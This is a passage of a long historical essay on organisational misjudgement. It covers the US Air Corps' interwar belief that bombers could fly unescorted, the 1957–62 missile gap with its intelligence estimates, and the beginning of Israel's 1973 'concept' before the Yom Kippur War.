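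Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics at the school, answered Arnold's report with eight pages of line-by-line criticism. He wrote that the P-26 was inferior to the latest foreign fighters, while the B-12 was the best bomber in the world. He also objected to the simulated warning network and to the restrictions the organisers had placed on the fighters. If he was right, the P-26s would have failed whether or not bombers in general were hard to stop, so their failure should have changed opinions very little.

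A better test took place at Fort Knox the same year. With a fuller network of ground observers reporting to a central control, fighters did intercept the bombers. Chennault concluded that fighters could do this if they had timely information and enough distance to act, and that bombers flying deep into enemy territory would need an escort to avoid heavy losses or failure. The officers who ran the Air Corps ignored him. Neither his manner nor his habit of arguing from the massed battles of the First World War helped his case.

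In 1936 another fighter specialist, Clayton Bissell, wrote that fighters could not neutralise bombers unless they were 40 to 50% faster. The B-17 prototype could reach about 236 miles an hour, so a fighter needed to reach between 330 and 354. Britain's Spitfire, which entered service in 1938, could reach about 360. Later B-17s were faster than the prototype, but a loaded formation cruised well below the aircraft's top speed. Bissell had stated in advance what would change his mind, as Jervis recommends, but the arrival of such fighters abroad prompted no general reassessment.

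The instructors did not know about radar, which British scientists first demonstrated in 1935. Hansell said after the war that the doctrine would surely not have developed if they had known, and that their ignorance had been an asset. He probably overstated this, since they could have kept the industrial targets and added an escort. But ground observers could also give warning, and exercises at Fort Bragg in October 1938, with civilians at most of the observation posts, convinced most doubters that such a network would work.

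By 1939 the school was therefore teaching that American fighters could find enemy bombers, while most of its instructors still believed that enemy fighters would not stop American bombers. The two beliefs are compatible only if fighters that find bombers cannot destroy many of them. Wilson argued that fighters should, for the time being, aim to harass attackers, because the United States had long borders and few fighters. That was sensible for the American coast, but Germany was much smaller and could concentrate its fighters along the routes to its factories.

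### How the belief became fixed

Air officers wanted independence from the Army, whose most senior figures opposed it. John Pershing, the American commander in the First World War, had declared that an air force could not win a war alone. The best answer to him was a bomber force that could defeat an enemy without the Army. Needing hundreds of costly escorts would weaken that argument, and Wilson pointed out in 1939 that every fighter built for escort meant fewer bombers.

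The Army's opposition also kept the theory from being closely tested. Because official policy was to defend the American coast, air leaders presented the B-17 to the Army and the public as an aircraft for finding and attacking ships, a job in which it would meet few fighters. The school could discuss attacks on a foreign economy only as abstract theory. In December 1935 Robert Webster, an instructor, complained that the air force course consisted of "grander principles" and asked for more work on the country's existing force. His superiors did not change the course. As a result, no one had to plan a raid on a defended German city and estimate how many bombers would return.

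Fighters' limited range was another reason for sending bombers unescorted. In 1933 John Curry, the school's commandant, called it "unthinkable" to confine bombing to the distance that fighters could fly. The school said that year that it would keep recommending an escort fighter, but most officers thought that a fighter with enough fuel to accompany the bombers would be too heavy to fight. They concluded that the bombers had to fly alone, and inferred from this that they could. *Airpower and the Cult of the Offensive* (Carter 1998), a study by a US Air Force major, describes this as an especially dangerous bias, in which planners believe that something is possible because it is necessary and they see no alternative.

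The doctrine always had some dissenters. By 1939 Millard Harmon, the assistant commandant, who disliked what he called "bombardment invincibility", had lengthened the fighter course. An anonymous reviewer of one of Wilson's papers objected to the school's view that escort was impracticable. But Chennault had retired in 1937, and bomber enthusiasts went on to the important posts. In August 1941 four former instructors, Harold George, Walker, Laurence Kuter and Hansell, wrote the air plan for a war against Germany. They asked for an escort to be developed quickly, which was the first official admission that bombers might need one, but they imagined it as a large aircraft with several gunners, in effect another bomber.

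It is less clear how far the wider Army had accepted the doctrine by then. *Airpower in 20th Century*, a multinational history of air doctrines, says that precision bombing became the official doctrine of the whole US Army before the country entered the war, but the Army's 1940 field manual still tied air operations to the plan for the ground campaign. The airmen had won the argument over what to build and whom to put in charge of planning, and those decisions turned out to matter more than the manual.

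### The evidence from combat

The first warnings came from the wars in Spain and China. In Spain, both sides eventually sent fighters to escort their bombers by day. In August 1937 the Japanese navy sent unescorted bombers against Chinese cities and airfields, and lost so many within days that it began to escort them. But these were small campaigns, and neither was an attempt to destroy an industrial economy.

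On 18 December 1939 the RAF tried something close to what the American doctrine proposed. It sent 24 Wellington bombers in formation, in clear weather, to attack German warships near Wilhelmshaven. Two turned back, and German fighters, alerted by radar, brought down 12 of the other 22. The Wellington had a powered tail turret, while the B-17 of that date had no tail guns. The RAF soon moved most of its bombing to the night. The following summer, in the Battle of Britain, German bombers suffered badly whenever their escorts ran short of fuel or lost touch with them, and Germany also switched to night raids.

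American airmen had an explanation for each case. German bombers carried few guns and flew too low, and British bombers flew below the altitude a B-17 could reach. When the RAF flew some early B-17s by day in 1941 and got poor results, the Americans replied that it had sent them in ones and twos instead of in proper formations. None of these points was foolish, but together they are a series of the small exceptions that Jervis described. If the doctrine had been right, three air forces would have been rather unlikely to reach the opposite conclusion within three years.

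The first American results were also misleading. The Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England, lost no bombers in its opening raid on Rouen in August 1942, but Spitfires had escorted the bombers. It began raiding Germany in January 1943, and in April it lost 16 of 115 bombers in a raid on Bremen.

On 17 August 1943 the Eighth attacked the Messerschmitt aircraft factory at Regensburg and the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt. Planners meant the two forces to cross the coast close together so that the German fighters could not deal with both. Fog held the Schweinfurt force on the ground for hours, and the fighters had time to land, refuel and attack again. The Eighth went back to Schweinfurt on 14 October. Histories of the campaign usually give these figures, from which the last two columns follow:

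| Raid | Bombers sent | Bombers lost | Loss rate | Chance of surviving 25 such missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regensburg, 17 August | 146 | 24 | 16.4% | 1.1% |
| Schweinfurt, 17 August | 230 | 36 | 15.7% | 1.4% |
| Schweinfurt, 14 October | 291 | 60 | 20.6% | 0.3% |

A crew's tour of duty was 25 missions. If a fraction p of the bombers is lost on each, and the risk is the same every time, then

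chance of finishing the tour = (1 − p)²⁵

For October this is 0.794²⁵, or about one in 320, and half the crews would be gone after three missions. To give a crew even odds of finishing, the loss rate has to stay below about 2.7%. Most missions were much safer than these, so the last column shows what the doctrine would have cost as a routine, and not what a typical crew faced. But a few bad days did great damage. A crew that flew all its missions at a 3% loss rate had a 47% chance of finishing. If two of the 25 were the Schweinfurt raids, the chance fell to 33%. (Many of the men who failed to finish became prisoners, so these are not death rates.)

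The crews' reports hid part of the problem by overstating German losses. On 17 August the bombers' gunners claimed to have shot down 288 German fighters, but German records show fewer than thirty lost. Several gunners often fired at the same aircraft, and each believed he had destroyed it. By their count, the formations were winning a battle of attrition, as the school had expected.

Pfeffer writes in an article for the Warfare History Network that after the August raids the crews and their commanders saw that such losses could not continue. The October raid led the Eighth to stop sending bombers deep into Germany beyond the range of escort fighters for the rest of 1943.

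### Escorts, and the belief that survived

Arnold had changed his mind before either Schweinfurt raid. In June 1943 he told his staff that he wanted fighters to escort the bombers all the way into Germany by January 1944, whether that meant adapting an existing type or designing a new one. The heavily armed escort that the 1941 planners had wanted was already failing. The YB-40, a B-17 with extra guns and armour, could not keep up with ordinary B-17s after the bombers had dropped their bombs.

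The solution was extra fuel in drop tanks, which a fighter carried under its wings or body and released before combat. From late July 1943, the tanks let P-47 fighters fly as far as the German border. The P-51 could fly much further. Its American manufacturer had designed it for Britain in 1940 with an engine that lost power at high altitude, and switching to the British Merlin engine fixed the problem. The P-51 began escort missions in December 1943 and reached Berlin by March 1944. In *The Evolution of Long-Range Escort Doctrine in World War II*, Lesher describes this as a change in doctrine from unescorted to escorted bombing.

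James Doolittle, who took over the Eighth in January 1944, also let the fighters leave the bombers and hunt German fighters wherever they found them. On 6 March the Eighth still lost 69 of the 730 bombers it sent to Berlin, more than on either Schweinfurt day, but Germany was now losing experienced pilots faster than it could replace them. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told interrogators after the war that the American air offensive would never have succeeded without the long-range escort.

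Faith in precise industrial bombing survived almost intact, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey, the official inquiry into the results, gave it mixed support. The Survey found no evidence that attacks on ball-bearing plants measurably affected essential war production, because Germany had stocks, dispersed its plants and redesigned machines to use fewer bearings. Only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within a thousand feet of the aiming point. But repeated attacks on synthetic oil plants in 1944 crippled the supply of aviation fuel. The Survey also thought that attacks on electric power, which the school had favoured but later planners had dropped, would have done serious harm. The instructors were right that a modern economy has weak points, but too confident that they could identify them and destroy them quickly.

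In *The Impact of Faulty Environmental Doctrine*, Mc Connell judges that high-altitude precision bombing was unworkable against Japan and credits Curtis LeMay's low-level incendiary raids with destroying the country's industrial base. Those raids burned whole districts, which the school had taught its students not to target.

### Doctrine or engines

Pfeffer rejects the idea that hubris or attachment to a theory caused the losses of 1943. The rival explanation is that no adequate escort could have existed sooner, because it depended on engines, fuel tanks and factories that were not yet available. This explanation has considerable merit. The version of the Merlin that made the P-51 effective at height did not exist until 1942, and the Air Corps of the 1930s had little money. The pessimism about range also came from outside the Tactical School. In 1941 Charles Portal, the head of the RAF,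 told Churchill that a long-range fighter could never hold its own against short-range ones, even though his bombers by then flew mostly at night and he had no daylight doctrine to protect.

Three years before Schweinfurt, Japan had already disproved the general claim that a single-seat fighter could not fly long distances and still fight. In the late summer of 1940, its Zero fighters were escorting bombers to Chongqing and back, a round trip of more than a thousand miles, with a drop tank and a single engine of less than a thousand horsepower each. The Zeros gave up armour to achieve this range, a trade-off the Air Corps might well have rejected.

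Drop tanks are the clearest evidence that doctrine held back the long-range escort fighter, because they could extend a fighter's range without a new engine. In February 1939 Arnold, by then chief of the Air Corps, forbade work on a 52-gallon tank for the P-36 fighter. The official reason was safety, though critics have suspected that he did not want fighters competing with bombers for money. Whatever his motive, the Air Corps did not treat fighter range as a problem worth solving, much as the planners in Lynn Eden's study did not treat fire damage as one.

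Engines probably explain why there was no P-51 over Germany in 1942, but not why the Eighth Air Force's P-47s had no drop tanks until the summer of 1943, or why the planners of 1941 asked for a flying gun platform. Doctrine may have delayed partial escort by a year. That escort would have covered much of the route to Schweinfurt, but not all.

### Whether it was a cult of the offensive

Carter defines a cult of the offensive as a belief in attack so strong that an organisation no longer compares the alternatives with reasonable objectivity when it develops and evaluates its doctrine. To prove one, he requires that the weaknesses of the doctrine were apparent at the time, that the organisation had the chance to consider the evidence, and that it still rejected reform. He excuses planners who were surprised by secret or unforeseen inventions. Of his three cases, he finds a cult in the RAF between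 the wars and in the Israeli air force before 1973, but not in the US Air Force of 1953–65, which admitted the strength of Soviet defences and planned in detail to overcome them. He names the interwar Air Corps only as a subject for further research.

On these conditions, radar is an excuse for much of what the instructors believed in 1935, but not for their treatment of the Fort Knox exercise. That exercise had exposed the weakness two years earlier with observers and telephones, and Chennault had brought it to the attention of the right people. The Air Corps considered his argument and set it aside without a fairer test, and did the same with foreign experience up to 1941. For those years the case meets Carter's definition, although less fully than the RAF's, because the school always conceded that an escort would be desirable and had a widely shared, if mistaken, engineering reason for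 doing without one.

The definition fits 1943 less well. Arnold had ordered a long-range escort, and the P-47s were getting their first drop tanks. The men who sent the bombers back to Schweinfurt in October knew about the losses there in August, but they thought hitting the ball-bearing plants was worth losing more bombers. That judgment rested on the half of the school's teaching that nobody had yet been able to check.

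## The missile gap, 1957–1962

The missile gap was the belief, common in the United States between 1957 and 1961, that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. In February 1960 American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961, but it had only four by then. The agencies argued over their estimates for years, recorded their disagreements and repeatedly changed their figures. Many of their papers are now public, so we can trace the error almost step by step.

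### Two earlier scares

Americans had already misjudged a rival's weapons programme twice. During the Second World War, physicists who had fled Europe had good reason to fear that Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, would build the first atomic bomb, and they pressed for an American one. But in June 1942 the German government decided against a full-scale project. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, armaments minister Albert Speer and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany was short of materials and labour.

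In November 1944, Alsos, an American mission that followed the Allied armies to find out what German scientists had achieved, reached Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. In April 1945, the mission found the Germans' most advanced reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave at Haigerloch.

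The American project continued even though the estimate of the German threat had changed completely, with almost no effect on policy. Its directors had considered other targets since at least May 1943, when they discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk. By late 1944, the war with Japan was reason enough to finish a weapon costing about two billion dollars. Joseph Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left because the German danger had gone.

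The second scare was the bomber gap of 1954–57, when the agencies believed the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, hundreds of long-range bombers. Observers at a Moscow air display in 1955 reported 28 of the new Bison bombers, but some had probably flown past twice. The U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, began crossing the Soviet Union in July 1956 and photographed far fewer bombers than analysts had expected. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that uses these episodes as a warning about AI, puts the number of Bisons at about 30 in 1956 and the total ever built at 93. The United States, meanwhile, had built a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers.

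Fear of Soviet missiles quickly replaced fear of Soviet bombers. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study of the episode, Bird and Bird recall that even as the bomber fear proved false, it became evident that the Soviets were putting their main effort into missiles. American analysts were right about that effort but wrong about what it would produce by 1961.

### An arbitrary five hundred

TASS, the Soviet news agency, published its *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* on 27 August 1957, and the Soviet Union launched the first Sputnik satellite on 4 October. American intelligence had missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, according to the introduction to a study by David (2020), a Smithsonian curator. Analysts who have just missed such developments have little reason to make low estimates of Soviet capabilities.

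In December 1957 the CIA's special estimate *The Soviet ICBM Program* judged that the programme had an extremely high priority and might already be on a "crash" basis. It estimated that the Soviet Union would probably have its first ten missiles at some point between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and could have 100 about a year later and 500 within two or three years. The analysts stated in a footnote that they had chosen the figure of 500 arbitrarily to represent a "substantial" force.

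*Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, an August 1958 estimate since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, repeated the figures. By then analysts knew of four to six long test flights, and they admitted having no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy the missile. In another footnote, they warned that the numbers measured what Soviet industry could do, not "probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles".

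Other people treated the estimate of what the Soviet Union could build as a forecast of what it would build. Daniel Ellsberg spent that summer at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In a memoir that *Are you really in a race?* quotes, he recalled official predictions that the Soviet Union would have several hundred missiles "almost certainly by 1960-61" and thousands later in the decade. In 1959 Neil McElroy, the secretary of defence, told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

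The first contrary evidence came from Soviet missile tests. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA internal history, describes a panel of outside experts who met in November 1958 and expected the Soviets to have made 30 to 40 tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been 25. It concluded that the pace was "deliberate", and the agencies dropped the idea of a Soviet crash programme. The panel could recognise the shortfall because it had written down what it expected, as Jervis would later recommend. It still thought the Soviets might deploy 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

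### From factories to launchers

The next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960), was the first to measure Soviet strength mainly by launchers rather than stored missiles. Nobody had identified an operational launch site, so the analysts derived their figures indirectly.

The analysts assumed for planning purposes that the Soviets had about ten missiles ready on 1 January 1960, then projected how many more the factories could produce. They also calculated that a Soviet planner would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to wreck the bases of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force. They saw no sign of the crash effort this would take, so they settled on 140 to 200. Parkinson and Potter explain that the low end of that range matched the output of one plant and the high end the output of two. Air Force intelligence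 reasoned instead from what it took to be the Soviet aim, "decisive military superiority", and forecast 640 launchers by mid-1963 and 880 a year later.

The table shows how the estimate for mid-1961 changed. The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | CIA or joint figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
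| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | no separate figure |
| Later count | 4 | | |

In February 1960 the Army and Navy's figure was 35 times too high. Over the next sixteen months they earned their reputation for having been right all along. The August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, offered three different programmes. For mid-1963 the CIA's director favoured a figure of 400 launchers, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200.

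Nearly all these figures rested on the assumption that the Soviets would deploy their first ICBM, the SS-6, in large numbers. The analysts understood the rocket quite well, and the outside panel had correctly estimated its weight and the size of its warhead. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, roughly twice as much as the American Atlas, depended on railways, and burned a fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. In about 1958 the Soviet leaders seem to have decided to deploy only a handful and wait for something smaller. They kept testing the SS-6 and used it to launch spacecraft, so from outside it looked as if they were preparing to deploy it. The analysts had judged the rocket's capability well but wrongly assumed that the Soviets would deploy it widely. Parkinson and Potter call this a mistake based on the strongest evidence available, which seems fair.

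By June 1961 the method was more refined, but the evidence was hardly any better. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agencies found reasonably good evidence for two to four launch complexes, each probably with four or six launchers, for a total of 8 to 24. The majority still estimated 50 to 100 launchers across 10 to 15 complexes, based on their sense of the programme's tempo and of the relationship between "what we have detected and what we are likely to have missed". Roughly three-quarters of the estimated force was an allowance for launchers nobody had detected. In an annex, the CIA (1961) acknowledged that its bomber figures rested on good production data, while its missile figures depended much more on insights into Soviet military thinking.

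### What the empty search meant

In early 1960 an interagency committee began examining every suspected launch site. The Air Force had briefed other agencies from its own long list of sites without sharing the data behind it. Earl McFarland, the committee's chairman and an Air Force colonel, reported that he had in effect served a summons on his own service. The committee eventually examined about 95 locations. It confirmed one, the known test range at Tyuratam, and classed four as possible, twelve as undetermined and the rest as doubtful or negative.

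The scarcity of evidence for a large Soviet missile force baffled the CIA's missile analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow. They had no photographs of launch sites, but that could be because the U-2 had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union. Inlow estimated from American experience, however, that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers and many factories, and he could not explain why there was so little trace of them.

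A rough calculation shows how much the empty search was worth. Suppose that photographs had covered a quarter of the likely areas, and that interpreters would have recognised any complex they saw. If the Soviets had one complex, the chance of missing it would be 75%. If they had ten, placed independently, the chance of missing them all would be

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6%

Finding nothing would then favour the small programme over the large one by about 13 to 1. However, interpreters did not always recognise what they saw. Plesetsk, the one real operational site, was a suspect for years before satellite photographs confirmed it in 1962. If interpreters recognised only half of the complexes photographed, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1. Finding nothing would still be meaningful evidence, and it would count most heavily against the largest estimates.

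The June 1961 estimate contains three answers to this problem. In one, the Army and Navy argued that American intelligence would have noticed the construction of launchers for such an unwieldy missile, so finding almost none was good evidence that almost none existed. In another, the Air Force made the worst-case assumption about concealment, holding that Soviet secrecy made it unreasonable to expect more than a small part of the programme to show. Its intelligence chief was considering about 20 further suspect areas, and wrote that if some of them proved to be mistakes, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them".

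The State Department's director of intelligence wanted the estimate to give the largest force the Soviets could possibly have, which he put at 200, alongside the probable force, which he put at 75 to 125. His numbers were much too high, but he was asking the estimators to distinguish the force to prepare for from the force to expect, which British planners had failed to do in the 1930s.

### Why the number stayed high

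Sputnik had convinced the public that the Soviet Union was ahead in rockets, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged that belief. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June. Khrushchev was bluffing, but this was hard to prove because his engineers had built and flown the missile.

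Alarm in Washington began before any estimate supported it. In November 1957, a committee of private experts first chaired by Rowan Gaither warned President Eisenhower that the Strategic Air Command might be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet missiles by 1959. The Gaither Report recommended raising the planned American ICBM force from 80 to 600. Eisenhower accepted little of the report, but newspapers had reported on it by December.

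Much of the reasoning came from RAND, where Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues had spent years calculating how many American bombers would survive a surprise attack. They had found a real weakness, since the bombers stood in the open on a limited number of known airfields. But the danger in any given year depended on how many missiles the Soviets had, and RAND relied on official intelligence for that number. Ellsberg remembered people at RAND working through the night to save the world. He and another young analyst did not join its generous pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect. He later learned the true number of Soviet missiles and wrote that it "invalidated virtually all the classified analyses" he had read or worked on for years.

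The services also had money at stake. Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and thought the footnotes supported each service's short-term interests. The Air Force, which would operate the American missiles, gave the highest estimate of the Soviet missile force, much as Van Evera's account of service rivalry predicts. But his account does not fit the Navy or the State Department. A large Soviet force threatening SAC's airfields would have been a strong argument for the Navy's missile submarines, yet the Navy gave a low estimate. The State Department had no missiles to buy, yet its June 1961 estimate was closer to the Air Force's than to the Army's.

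Politics made it hard to revise the estimate downwards. Stuart Symington, Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy, all Democratic senators with hopes of the presidency in 1960, had attacked Eisenhower for neglecting defence. In January of that year Thomas Gates, the new secretary of defence, told Congress that there was no gap, because the agencies now considered what the Soviets intended to do as well as what they could do. This sounded like a trick, and a week later Johnson opened a hearing by promising to find out why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, insisted that his analysts also had more evidence than before, and faced hostile questions until the evening. The senators complained that his forecast of at least 140 launchers was too low.

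Eisenhower had U-2 photographs that supported his doubts, but he could not publish them. The flights violated Soviet airspace, and Soviet radar had tracked them from the start, but the Soviet government kept quiet because it did not want to admit it could not shoot the aircraft down. If Eisenhower had published the pictures, Khrushchev would have had to respond, and the flights would probably have ended. They ended anyway on 1 May 1960, when a Soviet missile brought down Francis Gary Powers on his way to photograph the suspected sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. The flights were no longer secret, but the United States could not finish the search from the air.

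Even full publication might not have settled the argument. The photographs showed only that there were no missiles where the aircraft had flown, so a critic could argue that there were missiles elsewhere. Eisenhower's own agencies were also still forecasting hundreds of missiles. In January 1961, after Kennedy had won the election, Eisenhower said in his last State of the Union message that the bomber gap had always been a fiction and that the missile gap "shows every sign of being the same".

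Kennedy's secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he had found no gap. Kennedy said two days later that it was too early to judge.

### Corona, Penkovsky and the estimate of September 1961

The breakthrough had already begun in August 1960, when Corona, a secret satellite programme, returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. Another mission that December photographed an ICBM site for the first time.

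In October 1960 a new Soviet missile exploded at Tyuratam, killing the commander of the rocket forces, Marshal Nedelin, and many others. Moscow said Nedelin had died in an air crash. Over the following months, American analysts worked out what had happened from unusual flights into the area, a three-month halt in testing and reports from agents. They realised that the missile was a smaller successor to the SS-6, which helped explain why the Soviets had not built many SS-6s.

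The third source was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the CIA and the British. A report of 16 May 1961 recorded his view that the missile gap was a hoax and that the large Soviet ICBM force hardly existed. He also warned that there would be many missiles in time, because the state was directing the whole economy to building them. His testimony alone did not settle the question, and three weeks later the majority still estimated 50 to 100 launchers.

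Satellite photographs taken over the summer led the agencies to reduce their estimate to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), issued on 21 September. They now had good coverage of more than half of the likely areas and had positively identified three ICBM complexes. All three were still under construction, and their launch pads appeared to be for the new missile. Many of the sites the agencies had previously suspected were empty, and two of the five confirmed or possible complexes had not been on their earlier list.

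The same photographs supported the existing estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them within range of Western Europe. With direct evidence of production and deployment, the analysts had estimated this force well.

Only the Air Force rejected the new figure. Its intelligence chief thought there had been about 50 launchers in mid-1961. One of his four reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" indicated a substantial ICBM force. He was inferring Soviet capability from Soviet intentions, while others during the Berlin crisis were doing the reverse. He predicted about 250 launchers for mid-1963 and the other agencies predicted 75 to 125; the later count was 91.

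The agencies corrected most of their overestimate in two steps as better evidence came in. The declassified estimate of 7 June 1961 gives 50 to 100 Soviet ICBM launchers, and the September estimate gives 10 to 25. Popular accounts often get this sequence wrong. Both the essay *Are you really in a race?* and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quote Ellsberg's statement that a 1961 estimate found "exactly four ICBMs" at Plesetsk, against about forty American ones, and the essay attributes this finding to the June estimate. The figure of four comes from a reconstruction of the whole Soviet programme that American analysts made later in the 1960s.

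Ellsberg also concluded that the Soviets could not be set on world conquest as Hitler had been, because they could have built many more missiles in the years after their first test and had not. The small force was good evidence against a plan to attack in 1960 or 1961, but weaker evidence about Soviet aims over the longer term, because a patient enemy would also have waited for a better missile.

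### A thousand Minuteman missiles

In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced in a speech that American nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet Union's. The estimate of a missile gap had proved wrong, and the administration had said so in public, but the missile programme went ahead. By 1967 the Air Force had 1,000 solid-fuel Minuteman missiles ready in underground silos.

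The missile gap cannot have started the American ICBM programme, because the chronology in *Are you really in a race?* includes an American test flight in June 1957, two months before the Soviet success. The paper's suggestion that the scare brought the weapons forward by about five years is therefore hard to accept. The large number of missiles the United States built still needs explaining.

Bureaucratic bargaining best explains the size of the missile force. Thomas Power, the head of SAC, wanted as many as 10,000 missiles, while some of Kennedy's staff thought about 450 would be enough. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam reports that McNamara agreed with the staff but told Kennedy that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the most detailed study of the decision,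 also emphasises bargaining with Congress and the Air Force. On this account, the missile gap still mattered after it was discredited because it had shaped what Congress regarded as a respectable force.

The United States had also promised to defend Western Europe, which faced those 250 to 300 medium-range launchers. A president who wanted the allies to believe he would risk nuclear war for them had reason to want a clear lead, whatever the balance in ICBMs. This explains the wish for superiority, though it would justify 600 missiles as easily as 1,000.

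The American build-up can also be defended as insurance. Missiles take years to build, and in September 1961 the agencies still believed that the Soviets wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. Penkovsky had said much the same. Missiles in silos also solved the problem of vulnerable bombers that RAND had identified, which was real even if the predicted date was wrong. Under the decision rule given earlier, a small chance of a disabling attack could justify a large expense. But insurance doesn't explain why the missile order hardly changed when the estimate fell so drastically. The American build-up may also have encouraged the Soviet one that followed, in which case the policy helped to bring about what it was meant to insure against.

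### When American estimates ran low

American analysts also made large underestimates of Soviet weapons progress. On 20 September 1949, CIA analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one on 29 August. American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris from the test, and President Truman announced it on 23 September. The officials who worried about missiles in 1957 remembered this error, which gave them a fair reason to doubt reassuring forecasts.

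Wohlstetter's 1974 article in *Foreign Policy*, *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, compared the forecasts of Soviet strategic forces that secretaries of defence had given Congress since the early 1960s with what the Soviets later deployed. It found that the high end of the forecast range exceeded the actual number in only nine of 51 cases, and the low end never did. McNamara had said in 1965 that the Soviets had accepted defeat in the contest over numbers, but by about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States. The article disputed the common belief that the Pentagon always exaggerates, and it helped lead to Team B, a 1976 exercise in which outside experts challenged the CIA's view of Soviet aims.

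Critics replied that Wohlstetter had started counting just after the missile gap, and that in the same years the Pentagon had overestimated Soviet missile defences and multiple warheads. Both objections are sound, but they do not refute his figures. Satellites had largely solved the problem of counting existing launchers, but to forecast the number five years ahead, analysts still had to guess what Soviet leaders would decide. In 1960 they assumed that the Soviets would build as many missiles as their factories allowed, and a few years later they assumed that the Soviets would stop well short of American numbers.

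## Israel's assumption that its enemies would not attack, 1973 and 2023

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on the afternoon of 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur. Until that morning Military Intelligence, then the only Israeli body that assessed intelligence, had told the government that war was unlikely. Its officers had seen the armies gathering but misjudged whether Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would think an attack worthwhile. In 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, attacked and surprised the same organisation, which had spent much of the time since 1973 studying its mistake.

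### The concept

Israelis called the belief behind the surprise of 1973 "the concept". The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the outbreak of the war, described it as the belief that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. In most versions of the concept, Egypt could use long-range missiles instead of bombers to meet this condition.

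The concept was a sensible conclusion to draw from the previous war. In *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War*, Doran describes how Israeli jets attacked Egyptian airfields in waves on the morning of 5 June 1967, destroying aircraft on the ground and leaving Arab tanks exposed. Israel then captured the Sinai peninsula as far as the Suez Canal. An Egyptian general who hoped to retake it would want to deal with the Israeli air force first.

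Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late President Nasser and an aide to Sadat, had been passing secret papers to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, since about 1970. They showed that Sadat was pressing the Soviet Union for long-range bombers and missiles and considered them a condition for war. This was much better evidence than the Air Staff had for its estimate of fifty casualties per ton, because the analysts were reading the enemy's own reasoning. It also let them judge Egypt's intentions by counting its weapons. As long as the bombers had not arrived, they could assume that Egypt would not attack.

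### Sadat's smaller war

The count was useful only while Egypt wanted a war that needed bombers. In October 1972 Sadat told his commanders to prepare to fight with the weapons they had, and replaced his war minister, who had opposed this. He no longer planned to reconquer Sinai in one campaign. Instead, the army would cross the canal and hold a strip of the far bank to force the United States and Israel to negotiate.

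For this, Egypt had to keep Israeli aircraft and tanks away from a strip a few miles deep, which it could do without bombing Israeli airfields. New Soviet anti-aircraft missiles could cover that strip from the Egyptian side of the canal, and infantry could carry anti-tank missiles across. The commission concluded that the concept had "in practice become obsolete". During 1973 Egypt also began to receive Soviet Scud missiles that could reach Israeli cities, so even the original condition was partly met.

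Israeli leaders had some of this information ten months before the war. Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, an account based on the minutes, describes a meeting that Prime Minister Golda Meir called after Mossad sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of the month. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan said that Egypt's anti-aircraft weapons had improved and that Israel would now lose planes and pilots if it attacked from the air, but he expected only local shooting along the canal. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, put the chance that Egypt would try to cross it at "close to zero".

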